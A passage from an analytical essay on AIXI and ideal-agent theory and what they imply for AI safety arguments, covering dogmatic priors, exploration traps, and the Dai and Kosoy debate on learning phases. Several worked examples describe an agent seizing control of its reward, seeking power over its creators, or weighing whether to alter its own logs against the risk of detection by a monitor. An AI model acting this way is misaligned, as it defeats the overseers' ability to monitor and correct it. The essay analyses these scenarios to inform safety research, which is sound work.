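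But trusting a mentor to act alone is different from trusting one to take over halfway. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time. An observer deciding between a fair coin and a slightly biased one will eventually be 99% sure of the bias, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every toss.

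A simple program can also recognize when the observer becomes 99% sure, so the safety theorem covers that event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably leave the decisive toss to the mentor. This satisfies the guarantee, even though the agent's earlier choices made the event almost inevitable.

This is harmless with coins, but a pilot who would never fly into a storm may still crash after taking the controls inside one. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that mentors inherit the results of earlier actions, and that researchers need to study whether mentors can then avoid bad events. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions. A mentor who takes over from the original agent might be unable to stop that successor.

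## What the results mean for safety arguments built on ideal agents

Nobody can yet inspect a superintelligent system, so safety researchers sometimes ask what AIXI would do. They can prove things about AIXI because it is exactly defined and has unlimited computing power.

Leike and Hutter concluded from their bad priors that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", though it "may still serve as a gold standard for AI". These statements are compatible because, once someone has chosen a prior and a discount function, AIXI's value is the most that any agent can expect to earn under them. That value shows how far an approximation falls short, but it doesn't predict how capable systems will behave. Switching to another Bayesian ideal doesn't avoid the problem of bad priors. Leike and Hutter point out that reweighting the hypotheses can make any Bayesian mixture dogmatic if its environments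 respond to the agent.

### Whether a capable agent will behave like AIXI

A common argument is that a capable agent approximates AIXI, so if AIXI would do something, such as seize control of its own reward or carelessly drop an anvil on its own hardware, a capable agent will do it too.

The claim that AIXI would do X fails because there are many versions of AIXI, each with a different universal prior. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI imitates any given computable policy until the remaining discounted rewards are negligible. So if one program does X and another never does, some versions of AIXI do X and others don't. The claim that a capable agent approximates AIXI is also uninformative, because every computable agent approximates some version of it.

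If a safety argument names one prior, "AIXI would do X" is either true or false (ties aside), but the claim that an agent "approximates" AIXI is still a problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that finite computation can approach AIXI's value but not its actions. An agent with nearly AIXI's value has to act like AIXI only when acting differently would lose enough value. Suppose that, by the agent's own beliefs, seizing control of its reward is worth 1.0 and carrying on with its job is worth 0.9. An agent whose value at that moment is within 0.01 of AIXI's must then seize control with a probability of at least 90%, because it loses 0.1 whenever it doesn't. If seizing control were worth only 0.905, the agent could choose either, because carrying on would lose only 0.005.

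An agent's closeness to AIXI also depends on when it is measured. An agent whose expected value, measured from the first step, is within 0.01 of AIXI's can do anything in a situation to which the prior gave a probability of 1 in 200, because everything that happens there contributes at most 0.005 to that value. Safety arguments are often about such unusual situations.

Paul Christiano's essay *AIXI and Existential Despair* gives a detailed example of such an argument. Christiano imagines an AIXI-like agent with two models of the world. In the first, its choices enter the world from outside, so it sees no reason to protect the computer it runs on. In the second, physics already determines what that computer outputs, and the agent believes it controls nothing. Even if the agent is unsure which model is right, it acts as though the first were certain, because every action has the same value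 in the second. For example, if the second model has a probability of 90%, an action that is better by 0.4 in the first is still better by 0.04 overall.

Christiano then says that the behavior of a real, approximate agent depends on how its approximate inference works, and that a particular failure of inference might protect it. He is right to be careful here, because a conclusion about AIXI does not automatically apply to an agent that one could build.

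Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI at the University of Waterloo, disputes even the conclusion about AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs. As long as its actuators carry out the actions it chooses, this is simpler than deriving those actions from physics. If someone tampers with the actuators, AIXI can learn that too. The dogmatic prior is a further difficulty for both sides. "Keep anvils away from the computer" is a computable policy, so AIXI with some dogmatic prior follows it, whatever its other hypotheses imply about physics.

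The best-known claim of this type is in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also by Wyeth and Hutter, which says that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, no matter what form of reward they chose. The claim does not extend to every choice of prior. For example, if an obedient routine yields a reward of 0.9, a prior that assigns a little more than 10% probability to hell (zero reward forever) after any disobedience keeps AIXI obedient.

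A conditional claim survives these results. If successfully seizing control yields a reward of 1 forever and failing yields 0, an agent that maximizes reward will try to seize control whenever its estimated probability of success exceeds the value of its current routine. This follows arithmetically for any prior. Whether a real system will consider success that probable is an empirical question, and the dogmatic prior gives no reason to expect that it won't. A system that knows a lot about computers and people may estimate its chances quite accurately.

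### Whether an ideal agent finds out the truth

Another argument starts from the premise that an ideal agent will discover the truth about its world. Optimists infer that it will work out what people really want, while pessimists infer that it will notice when nobody is watching. On-policy convergence isn't enough to justify either inference, because it covers only the results of actions the agent actually takes.

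Suppose an assistant expects a reward of 0.9 from its work and believes there is a 20% chance that a monitor will end all its rewards if it alters its own logs. Altering them has an expected reward of at most 0.8, so it never does. Unless it gets evidence from somewhere else, its belief stays at 20% whether or not the monitor exists. The assistant could equally believe, wrongly, that asking its users a certain question will get it shut down. It would then never ask, and never learn that they would have been glad to answer. The same mechanism that protects the logs can therefore keep the assistant ignorant of what its users want.

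People often predict the result of a dangerous experiment from harmless ones, because they expect the same laws of physics to apply to both. An agent with a sensible prior could do this too. But a universal prior need not connect an untried action to anything the agent has seen, so it doesn't follow from an agent's accurate predictions of what it sees that it knows what would have happened if it had acted differently.

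Adding as much exploration as Inq does repairs this step, but it also brings the agent under the trap theorem.

Christiano has also argued that simulations might lead an ideal predictor to hold false beliefs. Some short programs compute whole universes, and a civilization in one of them might simulate worlds like ours to influence anyone who relies on the universal prior. The predictor would then expect its world to depart from ordinary physics at a moment that suits the simulators.

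For prediction alone, the theory limits how long such false alarms can last. Suppose that our world is deterministic with a complexity of 1,000 bits and that no departure ever happens. If $p_t$ is the probability the predictor gives to a departure at step $t$, then

$$\prod_t (1-p_t)\;\ge\;2^{-1000}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_t p_t\;\le\;1000\ln 2\approx 693 .$$

The predictor could expect a departure with 1% probability every day for about 190 years, but not forever. An agent could expect punishment forever if the supposed simulators punish only disobedience, because an agent that always obeys never sees the threat fail. Wyeth, who at first rejected Christiano's argument, now finds it plausible but considers it a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration, which seems right.

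### Whether a high score means capability in our world

A high Legg–Hutter score does not guarantee that an agent will be capable in our world, even if the reference machine is an ordinary one. It implies only that the agent's shortfall in our world is at most $S/w$, where $S$ is the agent's total weighted shortfall over all environments and $w$ is our world's weight. Suppose the two environments in Hutter's mirror-image pair of heaven and hell each have a complexity of 12 bits. Every agent's shortfalls in the pair add up to 1, so $S$ is at least $2^{-12}$, even for AIXI. The bound is therefore uninformative unless our world has a complexity below 12 bits. Real figures would differ, but a program for our world is surely longer than a program for a choice between two constant rewards.

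If we picked a machine on which our world has a very short program, the score would only test performance in our world. A more promising option is to give the agent data from our world and use its updated beliefs as weights, similar to the training that *From AGI to ASI* proposes for AIXI. But this still has the same gap, because no amount of data settles what follows an action that nobody has tried.

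An agent with a low Legg–Hutter score can still be dangerous. If our world has weight $2^{-30}$, an agent that does extremely well in it and fails in every other environment scores about one billionth. Tests of whether a system could harm us should therefore use tasks from our world.

### Arguments that hold under every universal prior

Several results don't depend on which universal prior the agent has, so a safety argument can use them without defending a reference machine:

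| Result | What a safety argument may take from it |
|---|---|
| On-policy convergence | A Bayesian agent comes to predict correctly what its own policy earns |
| Orseau's theorem | A fixed universal prior and perfect reasoning don't ensure that an agent ever finds the best behavior |
| Mirror-image heaven and hell | Intelligence can't replace information that the agent lacks when it makes an irreversible choice |
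| Trap theorem | An agent sure to learn the best behavior everywhere also tries whatever can destroy it, unless its reward is already near the maximum |

Arguments that need only one example are also safe. AIXI with a dogmatic prior reasons perfectly and has unlimited computing power, yet it can still guess wrong two times out of three about a sequence it knows. This example is enough to refute the claim that sufficient intelligence guarantees good behavior, even as measured by the agent's own reward, but supporting a prediction about how agents will behave takes more than one example.

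### A better prior or a learning phase

The 2015 results started a debate in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post about what to do if a universal prior is not good enough. Wei Dai wanted a better prior, while Vanessa Kosoy, who later developed delegative reinforcement learning, wanted a period of forced learning.

Kosoy argued that no correct prior exists and that developers should instead give the AI a "pure learning" phase, in which an operator overrides its controls and makes it produce many different outputs. An agent that wrongly expects hell would then see that hell doesn't follow. Kosoy expected all universal priors to lead to the same result if the phase was long enough, but conceded that a ridiculous prior would require an extremely long phase.

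Dai asked how anyone would know that the agent had explored enough, and proposed a prior with a large weight on a world just like ours except that lots of good things happen if someone blows up the sun. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.6 and gives a probability of 70% to the hypothesis that destroying the sun brings reward 1 forever and 30% to the hypothesis that it brings 0. Training doesn't change these probabilities, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for as long as the sun exists. When training ends, the agent sets about destroying the sun because it still expects a reward of 0.7 from doing so.

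This is the reverse of the dogmatic prior, and it is harder to correct. If an agent wrongly believes that an action leads to hell, forcing it to try the action can correct the belief, because the action turns out to be harmless. But when an agent wrongly believes that a fatal action leads to heaven, the trial that would refute the belief is itself fatal, so safe training cannot include it, however long the training lasts.

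Dai concluded that forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior, because the agent already explores as much as it should, and doesn't help enough with a bad one. In Dai's view, a learning phase would be useful only for "semi-good" priors that reliably become good after some safe amount of exploration, and Dai knew of no proposal for such a prior. Kosoy replied that even an AI given the right prior would need time to learn. Working out what a prior implies takes computation, and until the AI has done it, it effectively uses a blurred version of the prior. This is a good argument for a learning phase, but it doesn't remove the problem of the sun.

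The two also differed over what a "right" prior could be. Dai thought there might at least be a "right prior for me" that one could extract and build into an AI. Kosoy pointed out that an agent's behavior alone doesn't show which part is belief and which is preference. An agent that maximizes $\sum_x P(x)U(x)$ over possible worlds $x$ behaves the same if someone doubles $P(x)$ for one world and halves $U(x)$ for that world. Dai was already sympathetic to this idea. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, an earlier post by Dai, lists several interpretations of probability, and in 2015 Dai was mostly divided between thinking that probabilities measure how real each world is and thinking that they measure how much one cares about it. If the second is right, choosing a prior partly means choosing values, which no theorem about computation could do for us.

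Armstrong hoped to find the minimum rate of exploration an agent needs. He thought it might be easier to choose a rate that works for generic priors than to ensure that generic priors lead to enough exploration. Dai answered with the example of an experiment that would distinguish two theories of physics but destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether an agent should run it depends on how probable that theory is, so no single rate can be right for every prior. Dai also argued that an agent guaranteed to converge on the truth with any reference machine must try every course of action and will eventually kill itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a precise version of this argument five years later.

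Later work has partly met Dai's challenge to find a semi-good prior. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, a sane advisor who could destroy the sun but never does gives the agent evidence that destroying it would not lead to heaven. But someone has to supply the sane advisor and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

A later LessWrong proposal splits the learning phase into stages. The first stage runs a weak algorithm, and each later stage runs a stronger one that inherits what the previous one learned. Each algorithm must make few fatal errors during its stage. For example, an algorithm that risks one fatal error in a million steps can run for 10,000 steps at a total risk of 1%. If its successor has learned enough to risk only one in a billion, it can run for ten million steps at the same total risk. This works in a world where an agent can learn about each trap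 before reaching it. Nobody has shown that our world is like that, and one participant in a related discussion expected that it isn't.

### Repairing the framework

Some researchers think the negative results call for more work on AIXI. In the essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth argues that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how to align them. Wyeth wants researchers to prove AIXI's supposed limitations within the theory, and expects that many of these limitations can be repaired or won't arise in practice.

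Wyeth doesn't regard the bad priors as an obstacle. On this view, the choice of reference machine encodes some knowledge, and it is reasonable not to explore when exploring looks too risky. Developers can still correct AIXI's misconceptions by giving it a suitable record of interactions, instead of letting it learn by trial and error what its actions do. Such a record serves the same purpose as Kosoy's learning phase and has the same limit. It can correct beliefs about actions that someone has survived taking, but it can't include the results of an action that nobody would survive, such as destroying the sun.

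Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, address the objection that AIXI is not part of the world it acts in. They study a variant that treats its actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts both with the universal distribution, and they prove that commonly asserted failures of AIXI as an embedded agent occur within the theory. This is some progress, because the proofs give conditions for failures that had been described only informally.

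*Value Under Ignorance* replaces the agent's sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each whole history, partly so that designers can specify goals without giving the agent a reward it might seize. The utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that the distant future matters less and less. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ has utility $1-1/t$, the agent should press it eventually, but it always does better to wait one more step.

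Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts after a while, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance* suggests treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and having the agent assume the worst continuation. The two readings agree when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, but otherwise they can favor different actions. Suppose that rewards are either 1 or 2 and that each reward counts half as much as the one before. A safe action always gives 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. An agent that treats stopping as death, with a reward of 0 from then on, chooses the safe action, while an agent that assumes the worst continuation, a reward of 1 at every step,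 chooses the risky one.

| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the missing probability is treated as ignorance, the worst that can follow when a program stops producing output is a reward of 1 at every step, so the risky policy has the higher value. Whether AIXI takes a gamble can thus depend on how its designers interpret the missing output. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

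The new framework lets designers specify what an agent should want, but it leaves the choice of prior open, and AIXI depends on that choice as much as before. A dogmatic prior can make an agent expect the histories its utility function ranks lowest if it deviates from a particular policy, just as it can make an agent expect zero reward, provided that later observations can lower the agent's utility far enough.

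*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further in treating the agent as part of the world. Its agents hold beliefs about *universes*, which include the agent as well as its environment, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Their grain of truth must therefore cover the agents themselves, and the paper uses reflective oracles to provide it.

Beliefs of this kind can make an agent's own choice evidence about what similar agents will do. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the other copy does. An embedded agent that is sure its copy will make the same choice compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so it cooperates. The universal prior gives more weight to such similarities, because a universe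 with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

This removes one objection to safety arguments built on AIXI, that it can't reason about machines like itself. But the agents are guaranteed only to reach an approximate *subjective* equilibrium, in which each one responds well to its own beliefs. Suppose that each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. An agent that cares only about the next round thinks there is a 30% chance that the other player copies its move and a 70% chance that the other player always defects. Its expected score is 0.9 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it defects. The other player also defects, as both hypotheses predicted, so the agent still thinks there is a 30% chance that it is being copied. AIXI gets stuck with lever A in the same way.

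### Whether the theorems apply to trained networks

These results may not matter for real AI systems. The theorems concern agents with unlimited computing power, or guarantees that cover all computable worlds. Developers train neural networks with finite resources on data from one world, and nobody writes down a prior for them or proves that they maximize anything. Simulated training also restarts after each failure, so a fatal mistake ends only that episode.

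Some researchers therefore start from the training process. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different solutions. Some models memorize while others generalize, and some use tools harmlessly while others may develop deceptive tendencies. Its Alignment Project asks which measurable quantities distinguish these outcomes and which training conditions lead to them. AIXI cannot help answer these questions because it has no training process.

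*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points to another difference. Developers first train a language model to predict text and only afterwards adapt it for control, by adding tools and software that runs it in a loop. In brains, the paper argues, prediction is a byproduct of control. It calls the language-model design "Cartesian agency", a predictive core joined to an engineered runtime. This design shares AIXI's clear boundary between the agent and the rest, which makes oversight easier and also creates a bottleneck, but its core is a predictor. The reassuring results in this theory are the ones about prediction, so how far the alarming ones apply to language models depends on how strongly later training, or the software around the model, selects actions for reward.

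Kosoy gives the best reply to this doubt in the discussion under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Kosoy claims that to count as reasonable, a reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the limit when averaged over some natural prior. On this view, deep reinforcement learning must satisfy such a bound too, though researchers don't yet know how to describe the prior. One lead Kosoy cites is a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues on the functions that three-layer networks can learn. If this is right, the theory of ideal agents does apply to trained networks, and the question of the reference machine becomes the question of what counts as simple for a network.

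This reply depends almost entirely on the word "natural". Every computable policy is nearly optimal for some universal prior, so we learn nothing about a network from the fact that it is good relative to *some* prior. The claim is informative only if someone describes the prior and shows that it isn't dogmatic. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) surveys Kosoy's broader program, which tries to build the theory needed for such a description. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Will Petillo motivates this kind of work by saying that questions such as whether wanting things leads to power-seeking by default stay intractable as long as their terms are vague.

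Another, more modest reply needs no prior. The obstacle in the lever example is missing data, which a finite learner can lack just as an ideal one can. If a network in training picks some action with a probability of one in a million per attempt, it has only about a 10% chance of trying that action even once in 100,000 attempts. If it never does, its rewards contain no direct information about the action. The network may still generalize correctly from similar actions, but that depends on its training data and inductive bias, which somebody has to check.

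The limits on AIXI carry over to trained systems more easily than the predictions about it do. More computing power would not have let AIXI find out the reward from lever B, and the same is true of a network. By contrast, the prediction that AIXI would seize control of its reward is of little use for a network until someone has shown that the network maximizes reward and how likely it considers success. The trap theorem carries over least directly, since no real network is guaranteed to learn the best behavior in every computable world. Its practical use is as a warning to anyone who wants to build a network with that guarantee, and the warning becomes serious when a system moves from a simulator that restarts into the real world, where mistakes can be permanent.
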